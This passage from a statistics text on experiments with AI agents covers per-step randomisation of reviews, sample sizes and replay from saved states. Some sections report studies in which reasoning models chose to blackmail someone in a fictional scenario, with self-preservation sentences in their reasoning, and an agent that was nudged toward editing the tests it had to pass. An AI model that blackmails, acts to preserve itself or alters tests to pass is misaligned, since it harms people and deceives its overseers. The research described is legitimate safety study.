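For a tool-call review, the obvious control is to run the call directly. The estimated effect then includes everything that comes with a review, such as the delay and the extra text in the conversation. This is the effect that matters to a team deciding whether to pay for reviews.

Messages to the agent are less straightforward, because a hint may help through its content or because any interruption makes the agent reread its work. Comparing the hint with no message measures both effects together, so isolating the effect of the content requires comparing it with a neutral message of similar length and position. In Sawarni and colleagues' coding experiment, the agent received either a neutral note or one encouraging it to edit the tests. The estimates therefore show what the encouragement adds to a note, but not how the agent would have behaved without one.

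An experiment can randomise among three conditions, such as silence, a neutral message and the hint. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (Lin and Qian, 2026) provides an estimator and a sample-size formula for such designs. One of its examples is a trial that randomised people among no prompt, a prompt for a brief exercise and a prompt for a more demanding one. If each condition has probability one third, the standard error for comparing any two is about 22% larger than in a two-condition experiment with the same number of decision points.

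### Batches and failed interventions

When one review covers all the tool calls that an agent proposes in a turn, the batch is randomised with a single coin toss. A reviewer looking at one call can see the others and may change the plan for all of them, so separate tosses would not give separate reviews. In the customer-support experiment, the reviewer could replace an entire batch with a single call. Sawarni and colleagues count a batch in the group of every tool it contains, so their estimate for lookups includes reviews in which the reviewer was correcting a write in the same batch rather than the lookup. An experimenter who wants the effect for lookups alone can define a group of batches that contain only lookups.

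When an intervention fails to run because the reviewer times out or the message generator returns an error, the analyst should keep the call in its originally assigned group. Suppose that 20% of calls are hard and succeed 30% of the time, the rest succeed 80% of the time, and reviews have no effect. The overall success rate is 70%. If the reviewer times out on half of the hard calls and the analyst drops those, the remaining reviewed calls succeed 74% of the time. Moving the timeouts to the control group would bias the comparison further, because it would add hard calls to that group. When the generator failed in the coding experiment, Sawarni and colleagues sent a prepared note instead and kept the original assignment.

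Louie and colleagues handled the same problem differently. A software fault kept some activities from appearing, and in the main analysis they treated those occasions as unavailable for randomisation. They kept every occasion in a second analysis. The fault affected only two of the four activities, so the main analysis removed occasions on one side of the comparison. This is harmless if the fault occurred at random, an assumption the second analysis doesn't need.

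Analysing rollouts by their original assignment gives the effect of trying to intervene. *Realizing the potential of mobile interventions for education* calls this perhaps the most relevant effect in practice when some people ignore a prompt, and suggests instrumental-variable methods for estimating the effect of the prompted behaviour itself. The simplest such method divides the effect of assignment by the share of assigned interventions that ran. If assigning a review raises success by 4.5 points and 90% of assigned reviews run, those that run raise it by 5 points on average. The division is valid only if a failed review leaves the rollout exactly as the control condition would have.

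### Decision points defined by meaning

A harness can recognise a proposed tool call from its format, but it needs a detector that reads the conversation, probably another language model, to identify when an agent has contradicted itself, become overconfident or begun a harmful plan. Sawarni and colleagues therefore leave decision points based on these events to future work.

*Optimizing a Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention to Improve Dietary Adherence* is the protocol for a health trial with a similar structure. Participants answer short surveys, and an algorithm predicts whether they are about to break their diet. Each prediction of high risk creates a decision point. The researchers expected one or two decision points a day, or about 180 randomisations per person.

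For an agent, the detector has to run before the random assignment, and its version has to stay the same throughout the experiment. The experiment estimates the effect on the passages this detector flags, which may differ from the truly overconfident ones. If only 60% of the flagged passages are truly overconfident, and a warning raises success by 10 points in those and has no effect in the rest, the average effect across flagged passages will be 6 points. The experiment can't measure the effect on overconfident passages that the detector missed. Using a low threshold and logging the detector's score is therefore safer than using a strict yes-or-no rule, because the analyst can later compare the effects at high and low scores. People can check the detector by labelling a sample of flagged and unflagged passages, provided they see only the text from before the assignment.

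### Randomising steps or whole rollouts

Most randomised evaluations of agents randomise once per run. Arena, a platform that ranks AI models on its users' own tasks, draws an agent configuration at random for each session. Its method allows separate draws for the main model, the tools and other components, but its first Agent Arena leaderboard varied only the main model. In one week of data, sessions averaged about 16.5 tool calls, all made under that single draw. The experiment can therefore show which model completes more tasks, but not at which calls it gains its advantage. Two of the outcomes, how well an agent carries out a user's correction and how quickly it recovers from a command error, can be measured only after a mistake, so a model that makes fewer mistakes may be judged on harder ones.

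Sawarni and colleagues classify two other recent trials as randomised at the level of the task or rollout. One is a trial by Camuffo and colleagues of AI systems for business strategy, and the other is Agent A/B, which uses agents to test live websites. The level of randomisation determines which questions researchers can answer with an experiment, and how precisely.

Take 40 rollouts with 10 decision points each and a yes-or-no final outcome. Its standard deviation is 0.5 if about half the rollouts succeed. In the per-step design, a fair coin decides each review, and the estimate is the mean outcome over reviewed decision points minus the mean over unreviewed ones. Each rollout's outcome enters ten times. For $n$ rollouts with $T$ decision points, the estimate is approximately

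$$\hat\tau \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} W_i\,(Y_i-\bar Y), \qquad W_i=\frac{4}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(A_{it}-\tfrac12\right)$$

where $Y_i$ is the outcome of rollout $i$ and $\bar Y$ the average outcome. A fair coin toss has variance 1/4, so the sum of ten independent tosses has variance 10/4 and $W_i$ has variance $4/T = 0.4$. If single reviews have small effects, $Y_i$ is almost independent of $W_i$. With $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of the outcome, the standard error is then

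$$\sqrt{\frac{4\sigma^2}{nT}} = \sqrt{\frac{4\times 0.25}{400}} = 0.05$$

This is the same as for 400 separate rollouts with one coin toss each. Reusing an outcome ten times loses no precision here because the ten tosses are independent.

In the whole-rollout design, one coin toss sets all ten assignments. The sum in $W_i$ is then either 5 or −5, so $W_i$ has variance 4 and the estimated effect of reviewing all ten calls has a standard error of $2\sigma/\sqrt{n} = 0.158$. If the ten effects are additive, dividing by ten gives the average effect per review, with a standard error of 0.016.

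| Effect to estimate | Standard error, randomising each step | Standard error, randomising whole rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect of one review | 0.05 | 0.016, if effects add up |
| Effect of reviewing one particular step, such as the third | 0.158 | cannot be estimated |
| Effect of reviewing all ten steps | 0.5, if effects add up | 0.158 |

The whole-rollout design is about three times as precise for the average effect, because it compares ten reviews with none. A shop that only wants to know whether to leave the reviewer on all the time should use this design. But the per-step design also estimates the effect at each of the ten steps, with a standard error of 0.158, from the same 40 rollouts. Ten separate trials of four rollouts, one for each step, would have a standard error of 0.5 per step.

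Liao and colleagues compare this efficiency to that of factorial experiments, which vary several components at once so that every participant helps to estimate the effect of each one. *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits*, a review, criticises trials of complete programmes for revealing little about what each component contributes.

The calculation is approximate. If each review added 5 points, reviewing all ten steps might raise success from 25% to 75%, and the whole-rollout standard error would be 0.137 instead of 0.158. The step-level standard error of 0.05 would barely change. It matters more that the assignments are independent. If the harness tossed one coin for each block of five calls, a reviewed call would usually have four reviewed neighbours, and the simple comparison would measure the effect of five reviews together. The two designs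 also measure different effects when reviews duplicate one another, because randomising by step measures the effect of one review among many random ones, while randomising by rollout compares reviewing every step with reviewing none. An experimenter who needs both estimates can randomise most rollouts step by step and set aside some with no reviews and some with a review at every step.

### How many rollouts

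Liao and colleagues derived a sample-size formula for micro-randomised trials. Its central quantity measures how far the effect stands out from the noise. In the notation used here, it is

$$c = n\, d'\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}[I_t]\;e_t(1-e_t)\;Z_tZ_t'\right) d$$

The vector $Z_t$ describes how the effect may change over time, for example with a constant, the day and the square of the day. The vector $d$ holds its coefficients, divided by the standard deviation of the outcome, and the prime marks a transposed vector. $\mathbb{E}[I_t]$ is the share of participants available at decision point $t$, and $e_t$ is the assignment probability. The planner raises $n$ until a test with this value of $c$ has the desired power, using an F distribution to allow for small samples. *MRT-SS Calculator*, a web application from 2016, does these calculations.

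For HeartSteps, with 210 decision points and an assignment probability of 0.4, the formula gives 42 participants for 80% power to detect an average effect of 0.10 standard deviations when people are available half the time. Detecting an effect half that size requires 155 participants. Liao and colleagues admit that these numbers look unbelievably small. Such small samples are enough because the test pools comparisons within and between people across all the decision points, under the assumption that the effect changes smoothly.

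If the effect is constant, $c$ reduces to a single product. A test at the 5% level has 80% power when $c$ is about $(1.96+0.84)^2 = 7.85$. Let $m$ be the average number of decision points per rollout that belong to the group of interest, and $\delta$ the effect on the probability of success. With fair coins and a standard deviation of 0.5, the required number of rollouts is

$$n \approx \frac{7.85}{m\,\delta^2}$$

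| Decision points in the group per rollout | Effect of 10 points | Effect of 5 points | Effect of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 79 | 314 | 1,963 |
| 1 | 785 | 3,140 | 19,625 |
| 0.05 (one rollout in 20) | 15,700 | 62,800 | 392,500 |

The last row shows why rare tools get wide confidence intervals. In an experiment with 2,000 rollouts, a tool that appears in one rollout out of 20 has about 100 decision points. The standard error of its effect is $2\times0.5/\sqrt{100} = 0.10$, so the 95% interval extends about 20 percentage points in each direction. The other 1,900 rollouts add no information about this effect unless the analyst assumes that effects are similar across tools. In Sawarni and colleagues' phone-assistant experiment, the intervals for a rarely used time-conversion tool included both substantial benefit and substantial harm. To narrow the interval, experimenters can add tasks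 that require the tool, or decide in advance to pool it with related tools. Raising the review probability above 1/2 doesn't help, because the factor $e_t(1-e_t)$ is largest at 1/2.

Liao and colleagues derived their formula for proximal outcomes. With a final outcome, every decision point in a rollout shares the same noise, but the calculation for 40 rollouts shows that the formula still works approximately if effects are small and the tosses are independent. Correlation between errors also did not reduce power in Liao and colleagues' simulations. The size of the effect usually does change, because one intervention may do little to a final outcome. In HeartSteps, Qian could not detect an average effect of the first five weeks' activity suggestions on step counts in the sixth week.

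Overestimating the effect or the number of decision points leaves an experiment underpowered. A pilot should therefore use the planned assignment rule, since reviews can change how often the agent proposes each tool. Testing many groups also requires more rollouts. With 49 groups, as in the phone-assistant experiment, two or three intervals would exclude zero by chance even if reviews had no effect. Dividing the 5% level among 49 tests would prevent most such errors, but each test would need a little over twice as many rollouts. When the experiment compares several types of intervention on a continuous score, confidence intervals can be reliable even in small samples. In simulations from *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments* (2025), 95% intervals had close to their stated coverage with only 15 participants, though the estimates varied almost twice as much as with 50.

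### Interference between rollouts

These calculations assume that rollouts don't affect one another. Agents with long-term memory easily violate this assumption. *The Agent A/B Test Whose Variants Quietly Shared Long-Term Memory*, an engineering blog post on tianpan.co, illustrates the problem with an invented example rather than measurements. Two versions of an agent read and write the same store of notes about a user, so each works partly from notes the other wrote. After the better version replaces the other, it reads only its own notes, and its performance drifts away from the experimental result. The post recommends giving each version a separate memory and logging any reads that cross between them.

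Under per-step randomisation, memory can't be separated by treatment arm, because a single rollout contains both reviewed and unreviewed calls. Each rollout instead needs its own copy of the memory, taken from the same starting state and deleted at the end. If the product depends on memory that persists between sessions, the independent unit is the user. The analyst then treats all of a user's sessions as one long history and computes standard errors across users.

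Caches that return an old answer to a similar new question cause the same problem. Suppose a review improves an answer and raises success by 10 points, and half of the unreviewed calls in other rollouts get the improved answer from the cache and benefit fully. The measured effect falls to 5 points, although the reviews are as useful as before. Human reviewers can also carry information between rollouts, because someone who has just solved a task in one rollout knows the answer when it comes up in the next. Assigning reruns of a task to different reviewers reduces this problem. A busy reviewer may also rush one case because of another.

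An assignment rule can use the history of its own rollout and still keep rollouts independent, for example by reviewing with probability 0.8 after an error in the same rollout and 0.3 otherwise. Rollouts become dependent when the rule also learns from earlier rollouts, for example by reviewing more cancellations because reviews helped before. Each assignment is still random with a known probability, so weighting can still remove the bias from unequal review rates. But a lucky streak in early rollouts changes the assignments in many later ones, so standard errors that treat the rollouts as independent may be wrong. A simple solution is to change the rule only between batches of several hundred rollouts and estimate the effect in each batch separately.

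### Repeated rollouts of the same task

Benchmarks have a limited number of tasks, so experimenters run each one several times. In the customer-support experiment, Sawarni and colleagues used 114 original tasks and 114 variants, with ten rollouts of each per agent. They calculated confidence intervals as if each agent's 2,280 rollouts were independent, although rollouts of the same task have the same difficulty.

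Rollouts of the same task share its difficulty, but this has little effect on the estimate's precision when assignments are drawn independently for each rollout, since an easy task then contributes about equally to both sides of the comparison. For a group with one decision point per rollout, the standard error with independent assignments is 0.021. If half the variance in outcomes comes from differences between tasks, the standard error rises to 0.049 when all ten rollouts of a task get the same assignments, as they would if the harness derived its random seed from the task's name.

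Tasks also matter when the effect itself varies between them and the experimenter wants to generalise to new ones. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the true effect across tasks, $J$ the number of tasks and $P$ the total number of decision points in the group. If the tasks contribute equally, the standard error is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{J}+\frac{4\sigma^2}{P}}$$

Reruns reduce only the second term. With $s = 0.10$ and one decision point per rollout, 2,280 rollouts spread over 228 tasks give a standard error of 0.022, barely above the 0.021 for independent rollouts. Spreading them over 20 tasks instead raises it to 0.031. When more tasks are available, adding them therefore reduces the standard error more than rerunning existing ones.

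The confidence intervals for broad groups in the customer-support experiment are probably close to correct, but those for a rare tool may be too narrow because the tool may appear in only a few tasks. Suppose it appears in five tasks with ten rollouts each, and reviewing it raises success by 60 percentage points in some tasks and has no effect in the others, so that $s$, the standard deviation of the effect across tasks, is about 0.3. Treating the 50 rollouts as independent gives a standard error of about 0.15, but the correct figure is nearly 0.20.

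To account for this, the analyst sums the contributions of all rollouts of each task and measures how much these totals vary between tasks. Each original task and its variant should form one cluster, which leaves 114 clusters in the customer-support experiment. With only five clusters, even this method gives unreliable intervals, and the experimenter needs more tasks that use the tool. If the question concerns only the tasks already in the benchmark, the variation between them is part of what is being estimated, so the analyst can treat the tasks as fixed.

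## Replaying a rollout from a saved state instead

A harness can often save the state of an agent's rollout at a decision point, then run the rollout forward from there both with and without the intervention. This design, called replay or branching, can measure the intervention's effect at one particular moment of one rollout. A doctor can't make the same comparison in a patient, because the patient can't go back to last week and take the other drug.

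### Saving, branching and comparing

The harness freezes the agent's proposed action and logs the history, as it would before a coin toss. It then takes a snapshot of the conversation, the environment (files, databases, running programs) and its own counters, such as the number of steps left. It copies the snapshot several times, applies the intervention in some copies and the control condition in the others, and lets the agent finish the task in each. The difference between the two groups' mean outcomes estimates the effect.

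The saved state needs to include the environment as well as the conversation. *AgentRewind* (2026), which describes a system for returning failed agents to an earlier point, reports that recovery is difficult unless the system also rewinds the environment, because changes made by the discarded steps otherwise remain. Its recovery test continued each of 50 failed runs twice from identical copies, once with rewinding and once without. Both continuations received the same message about the repeated failure, so the message alone can't explain the difference between them.

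The control runs have to be new runs when the experimenter selects states from failed rollouts. Suppose the agent succeeds half the time from a certain state. If the experimenter reruns failed rollouts from that state with a useless intervention, half will succeed. New control runs would also succeed half the time, which shows that the intervention did nothing. If the experimenter selects states without looking at the outcome, the original rollout can be one of the control runs.

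### Which effect replay estimates

For a snapshot with history $h$, the comparison estimates the blip $b(h;\pi)$. A complete history rarely occurs twice in randomised rollouts, but replay lets the experimenter repeat it as often as they like.

The experimenter can also choose any continuation policy $\pi$. To estimate $b(h;\pi_0)$, they switch off all later reviews in both sets of copies. An average over many snapshots still depends on the reviews that came before the snapshots, so an experimenter who wants the value of a first review should take snapshots from rollouts without reviews.

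Because the agent's later choices vary at random, a single pair of continuations is weak evidence of the intervention's effect from a saved state. If the agent succeeds 70% of the time with or without the intervention, 21% of pairs will have a failure without it and a success with it, and another 21% will have the reverse.

### The cost in runs

If the agent succeeds about half the time from one saved state, running $m$ continuations with the intervention and $m$ without gives an effect estimate with a standard error of $\sqrt{2\times0.25/m}$. A standard error of 0.05 therefore takes 200 continuations of each kind. Measuring the effect at every step of a rollout with ten decision points would take 4,000 continuations.

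Estimating the average effect over many states takes fewer continuations than estimating the effect at each state, because one pair from each state is enough. The two continuations share the difficulty of their starting state, and subtracting one outcome from the other removes it. Suppose the outcome's total variance is 0.25, with 0.15 arising after the saved state and 0.10 coming from differences between states, as when the agent succeeds 82% of the time from half of the states and 18% from the rest. The difference within a pair then has a variance of 0.30, and 200 pairs give a standard error of $\sqrt{0.30/200} = 0.039$ for the average effect over those states. Generalising to other states adds the variance of the true effect between states, but if that effect has a standard deviation of 0.10, the standard error barely changes.

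| Design | Effect | Runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay, 200 continuations per arm | At one state | 400 continuations | 0.05 |
| Replay, one pair from each of 200 states | Average over states | 400 continuations | 0.039 |
| Randomising ten decision points per rollout | Average over decision points | 40 rollouts | 0.05 |

Randomising within rollouts doesn't require restarting from a saved state, and 67 rollouts with ten decision points each would also reach 0.039. If the 400 continuations start halfway through the task on average, they take as much compute as 200 full rollouts, and the experimenter also needs rollouts to supply the saved states.

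Replay compares better with randomisation when the decision of interest occurs less often. For a decision that occurs once per rollout, randomisation needs 667 rollouts, while replay needs 200 rollouts to reach the states and the equivalent of another 200 for the continuations. Under these assumptions, the two designs need the same amount of compute at a little over two decision points per rollout.

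Replay's advantage over randomisation is largest for rare tools. If a tool appears in one rollout in 20, randomisation needs about 13,000 rollouts. Replay can run 25 pairs of continuations from each of 15 saved states, which gives a standard error of 0.038 if the true effect has a standard deviation of 0.10 between states. Finding the states takes about 300 rollouts, and the continuations use as much compute as another 375. However, the 13,000 randomised rollouts could also be used to estimate the effects for all the other tools.

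### Rescues and harms in a recovery experiment

*When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used paired replay to study how agents recover from bad information. The language model Qwen3-14B acted as the agent, doing household tasks in a text simulation called ALFWorld. A quarter of the way through a task, the harness either showed the agent the correct observation or replaced it with one from two actions earlier. The agent continued without help in one branch, while in the other the harness performed a "refresh", looking at the surroundings again and adding the current observation to the conversation.

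The model always chose its most probable next word, so chance played no part in the difference between branches. For each task, the experiment could therefore show whether the refresh turned a failure into a success (a rescue) or a success into a failure (a harm). Randomised rollouts can't separate the two. But the result may not hold for an agent that samples its words.

Among 106 tasks, an immediate refresh after an outdated observation rescued 17 and harmed 10, a net gain of 6.6 percentage points. After a correct observation, it rescued 2 and harmed 6. Even without sampling noise, 106 tasks are too few to establish the direction of the first effect, which has a 95% interval from −2.8 to 16.0 percentage points.

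Another comparison suggests that new information wasn't the main reason the refresh helped. In a separate set of 67 tasks, a refresh four actions after the outdated observation rescued ten. Having the harness run the same query but hide the result from the agent also rescued eight of those ten. An experimenter who compared only a full refresh with no refresh would probably have attributed the rescues to the observation's content.

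Xiao and colleagues then used the pairs to train a rule for deciding when to refresh. On 75 new tasks, each run under four observation conditions, the rule raised success from 70.33% to 73.33%, rescuing 11 runs and harming 2. A simpler rule that refreshed about as often, but based only on whether the observation looked wrong, raised success by 2 points. The one-point difference between the rules is too small to be statistically clear.

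### Finding the step behind a failure

Developers also use replay to find which of the agent's own steps caused a failure. *Causal Agent Replay* redraws the agent's action at one step, reruns the rest of the rollout and compares the results with the original outcome. This can make an irrelevant early step look decisive, because rerunning from that step also redraws the later step that was decisive.

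*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) gives an extreme example of this, using an artificial four-step run in which each step is 0 or 1. The second step is a retrieval, and the last is a tool call that copies the retrieval's value with probability 0.9. The outcome is the average of those two values, and the other two steps affect nothing. In a run where the retrieval and the tool call are both 1, the outcome is 1. Redrawing the irrelevant first step lowers the expected outcome to 0.5, exactly as redrawing the retrieval does.

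*Causal Agent Replay* handles this by selecting the latest step whose effect is still distinguishable from zero. In 60 simulated runs of Mahale's example, this rule always selected the tool call. Mahale's alternative, which reuses the original random draws for all later steps, selected the retrieval in 52 of the 60. The outcome becomes fixed at the tool call, which usually copies the value the retrieval supplies. Mahale's method can miss the retrieval because, in about one run in ten, the tool call reverses the retrieved value and the two influences cancel, making the retrieval's estimated effect exactly zero.

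New control runs also solve the problem of the irrelevant step. If the harness keeps the original opening step and reruns the rest, the expected outcome is 0.5, the same as when it redraws that step. If it keeps the retrieval at 1, the expected outcome is 0.95, so redrawing the retrieval lowers the expected outcome by 0.45.

Redrawing also misses the effect of an action that the agent always takes at a given step. The agent will take the same action again, so the estimated effect is zero, even if a reviewer could change the outcome by blocking the action.

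The evidence for *Causal Agent Replay* comes from synthetic models with known answers. In one, a run fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. The method's Shapley values, which average each step's contribution over combinations of the other steps, were 0.44 and 0.45 for those two steps and approximately zero for a third, compared with an exact total of 0.91. These tests show that the calculation works, but not that it finds the causes of failures in real agents.

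*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) tests a method for repairing failed runs on four benchmarks covering arithmetic, programming, web questions and medical browsing. For each step of a failed run, a language model proposed up to three small corrections, and the step counted as responsible for the failure if any of them led to success. The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%).

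This figure overstates what a reviewer could achieve. Counting the best of three attempts inflates the repair rate whenever outcomes vary by chance. If each rerun has a 20% chance of success whatever the correction, at least one of three will succeed 49% of the time. The experiment had no reruns with the step left unchanged, which would have measured this chance rate. The prompts for corrections also contained the correct answer as a reference. Removing it lowered the repair rate by 21 percentage points on the web questions and 6 on medical browsing. On those two benchmarks, a language model predicted whether the corrected run would succeed, and the harness never ran it.

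### Edits the agent would not have made

With replay, an experimenter can put any text into the agent's history, including text the agent would never produce. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested whether this matters in *Thought Branches*. They gave reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, a fictional scenario in which a model could blackmail someone. They then inserted sentences into the model's reasoning that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Some sentences were handwritten, and others came from different models or from other runs of the same model. For comparison, the researchers also sampled new sentences from the model at the same point and kept those with the intended meaning.

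The handwritten and borrowed sentences barely changed the rate of blackmail. The resampled sentences had much larger effects, and for some intended meanings they eliminated blackmail. The handwritten sentences often didn't fit the surrounding reasoning, and the model ignored or quickly overrode them.

This resembles a positivity problem. In ordinary rollouts, the agent would almost never write the handwritten sentence at that point, so there would be no data on what follows it. Replay can create that data by inserting the sentence, but the case is unusual, and a near-zero effect there doesn't show that doubt is unimportant when the model expresses it naturally. Resampled sentences are also imperfect, because those in which the model expresses doubt may contain other things that discourage blackmail, and the estimate includes their effects.

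A reviewer's hint is different because it will also come from outside the agent in deployment. The experimenter should therefore deliver it as it will appear there, in a separate message from the actual reviewer. Rewriting the agent's own reasoning to mimic a hint would test a different intervention.

Macar and colleagues also found that models often return to an idea after the experimenter removes it. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after roughly one to four rounds of resampling and had almost no effect on the decision to blackmail, while sentences that made a plan had more influence. An agent may likewise propose a blocked tool call again at the next step, so blocking it once can have a much smaller effect than blocking it throughout the rollout.

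### Checking cheap step scores against replay

Replay takes a lot of compute, so developers often rely on scores that take less to estimate how much each step contributed. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, 2026) compared two such scores with replay in ALFWorld. One came from a language model judge. The other, called implicit credit, measured the probability that a model assigned to the agent's action when given the outcome.

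Zhang first checked whether repeated replay measurements gave similar results. The study took four steps from each of 43 rollouts and compared the agent's action at each step with four alternatives, using 16 continuations per action. It then repeated the measurement with new random draws, for a total of 27,520 continuations. The sizes of the effects in the two measurements had a correlation of 0.74, but the rank correlation, which uses only their order, was 0.33. Many effects were small or tied. In the second measurement, the effect was distinguishable from zero at only 3 of the 172 steps, because 16 continuations per action can leave a standard error as large as 0.14.

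The judge's scores and implicit credit agreed weakly with replay at best. The median rank correlation within a rollout was 0.11 for the judge and 0.02 for implicit credit, and the latter is statistically indistinguishable from zero. These comparisons used only three continuations per action, so noise in the replay would have lowered the correlations. With 16 continuations, the judge's median rose to 0.78, but Zhang could calculate it for only 13 of the 43 rollouts, and the interval extended to zero.

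Zhang also tested whether the scores help choose where to intervene. In 30 failed rollouts, changing the action at a step chosen by implicit credit raised success by 8.5 percentage points over rerunning the original action there. The advantage over changing an action at a randomly chosen step was only 3.3 points, with an interval from −2.1 to 13.3. Most of the gain may therefore have come from finding a better action rather than choosing the right step.

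Scores can also depend on the scoring method. *Agent Step Value* (2026) scored the same steps with different configurations, which gave different labels (helpful, neutral or harmful) in 48.3% of comparisons. Repeating the same configuration gave different labels in only 0.3%. Consistent results from one scoring method are therefore weak evidence that its scores are correct.

### What a snapshot cannot restore

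The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026) lists hidden state, irreversible operations and changing external services as limits on replay. The harness can't unsend an email, and a shop's website may have new prices by the time the second branch visits it. Simulated tools avoid both problems, but an intervention may lead the agent to ask for something the simulation doesn't cover.

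Some environments don't support snapshots. *Lost in Recovery* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer through its screen, rebuilt each state by repeating the saved actions from the beginning. Small differences in timing could make the rebuilt run diverge from the original, so it tried up to three times. If the study dropped the states it couldn't rebuild, the average effect may not apply to the screens where timing matters most.

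Hosted language models add another source of variation. Mahale cites a test in which 1,000 answers to the same prompt included 80 different texts, even at the setting meant to remove randomness, because the load on the server varied. This doesn't bias a comparison of averages as long as both arms run under the same conditions, but it undermines counts of rescues and harms, which require that only the intervention differs between branches. Running the control condition twice from each state shows how often outcomes change without the intervention.

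Live users can't be restored either, because a customer remembers the first conversation. A simulated customer can be reset, but the estimated effect depends on how the simulator behaves. Suppose 60% of tasks succeed when the agent asks no clarifying question, and 70% succeed when it asks one and the customer answers. With a simulator that always answers, the estimated effect of asking is +10 points. If 30% of real customers would leave instead of answering, only 49% of tasks succeed when the agent asks, and the true effect is −11 points. Randomising within rollouts has the same problem with simulated customers, but it also works with real ones.

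### Choosing between the designs, or combining them

Randomising within rollouts is the only choice when the harness can't restore the state. It also takes less compute to estimate average effects this way when each rollout contains many relevant decision points. Replay is better for studying one particular state, such as the moment before a serious error, and for tools the agent rarely uses. It also suits questions about what happens if nobody intervenes again, because it doesn't depend on a long run of coin tosses all coming up "don't intervene".

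An experimenter who can restore states can combine the designs by randomising within every rollout, saving a snapshot at each decision point, and replaying a random selection. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, provide a suitable estimator, which they developed for training agents that answer questions by searching. It starts with a predicted effect $d$ for each decision, which could come from the randomised rollouts. The harness then replays the decision with a known probability $q$ and observes the difference $D$ between the two branches. With $S=1$ for replayed decisions and $S=0$ for the others, the corrected estimate is

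$$\hat\Delta = d + \frac{S}{q}(D-d)$$

The estimate is correct on average even if the predictions are poor, provided the analyst fixes them before collecting the replays. Its variance is

$$\frac{\sigma_D^2}{q} + \left(\frac{1}{q}-1\right)(d-\Delta)^2$$

where $\Delta$ is the true effect and $\sigma_D^2$ the variance of the difference within a pair. With $\sigma_D^2 = 0.30$, $q = 0.1$ and a prediction that is off by 0.10, the two terms are 3.00 and 0.09. The average over 2,000 decision points, of which the harness replays about 200, then has a standard error of 0.039, the same as for 200 pairs without any predictions. Better predictions would hardly help, because almost all of the variance comes from chance within the pairs.

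The weights allow the experimenter to replay some decisions more often than others, such as those that involve a rare tool, without biasing the overall average. But concentrating replays on uncertain predictions doesn't necessarily make the estimates more accurate. In a simulated environment with known effects, Meng and colleagues found a typical error of 0.116 for the predictions alone. Adding replays reduced it to 0.067 when the selection rule favoured decisions with uncertain predictions and more influence on training, and to 0.065 when all decisions were equally likely to be selected.

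## Estimating the effect of a single intervention

A randomised experiment produces a log of histories, assignments, assignment probabilities and outcomes. The easiest effect to estimate from this log is $\tau(G;g)$, the average effect of one intervention within a group $G$ of decision points while later interventions stay random.

### Weighting by the assignment probability

The simplest estimate is a weighted difference in means. With $N$ decision points in the group and $Y$ for the outcome of the rollout, it is

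$$\hat\tau_{\text{IPW}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum\left[\frac{A_t\,Y}{e(H_t)} - \frac{(1-A_t)\,Y}{1-e(H_t)}\right]$$

If the harness reviews refunds with probability 0.8, about four refunds in five get a review. Counting each of them 1/0.8 = 1.25 times makes them stand in for all the refunds. They represent the others fairly because the coin toss has no connection with how a refund would have turned out. For any history,

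$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{A_tY}{e(H_t)}\,\middle|\,H_t\right] = \frac{e(H_t)\,\mathbb{E}[Y\mid H_t, A_t=1]}{e(H_t)} = \mathbb{E}[Y\mid H_t,A_t=1]$$

and the same holds for unreviewed calls with $1-e(H_t)$. The argument needs correct assignment probabilities, but no model of the agent.

In the earlier example of refunds and lookups, reviews had no effect, yet 63% of reviewed calls and 85% of unreviewed calls succeeded. With 100 calls of each type, the harness reviews 80 refunds, of which 48 succeed, and 10 lookups, of which 9 succeed. The weighted number of successes is 48 / 0.8 + 9 / 0.1 = 150 out of 200. Among the unreviewed calls, 12 refunds and 81 lookups succeed, and the weighted number is 12 / 0.2 + 81 / 0.9 = 150, so the estimated effect is zero.

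The weighted difference is correct on average over many experiments, but it can be far off in any one of them. Suppose a fair coin assigns 60 of 100 calls to review, and 42 of the reviewed calls and 24 of the 40 unreviewed calls succeed. The success rates are 70% and 60%, but the formula gives 0.84 − 0.48 = 0.36, because it divides both sums as if each group had 50 calls. Dividing each sum by the total of its own weights gives an estimate of 0.10. Adding predictions of the outcome has the same benefit and can also remove other noise.

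### Adding predictions

Augmented IPW (AIPW) uses two predictions for each decision point: $\hat\mu_1(H_t)$, the expected outcome with the intervention, and $\hat\mu_0(H_t)$, the expected outcome without it. Each decision point gets a score,

$$\psi_t = \hat\mu_1(H_t)-\hat\mu_0(H_t) + \frac{A_t}{e(H_t)}\{Y-\hat\mu_1(H_t)\} - \frac{1-A_t}{1-e(H_t)}\{Y-\hat\mu_0(H_t)\}$$

and the estimate is the average score in the group. The difference between the two predictions is the model's guess at the effect. The next term applies only to decision points with the intervention, and corrects the guess by the amount that $\hat\mu_1$ missed the outcome. The last term does the same for $\hat\mu_0$ at decision points without it.

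In an example with 100 decision points, a fair coin decides whether each call is reviewed, and the predicted probability of success is always 0.7 with review and 0.6 without. Of the 50 reviewed calls, 35 succeed, and of the 50 unreviewed calls, 30 succeed.

| Assignment and outcome | Decision points | Predicted effect | Correction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed, success | 35 | 0.1 | 2 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.6 | 0.7 |
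| Reviewed, failure | 15 | 0.1 | 2 × (0 − 0.7) = −1.4 | −1.3 |
| Unreviewed, success | 30 | 0.1 | −2 × (1 − 0.6) = −0.8 | −0.7 |
| Unreviewed, failure | 20 | 0.1 | −2 × (0 − 0.6) = 1.2 | 1.3 |

The average is (24.5 − 19.5 − 21 + 26) / 100 = 0.10. A single score isn't an estimate of the effect at that decision point. An effect on a success rate must be between −1 and 1, and two of the four values are outside that range.

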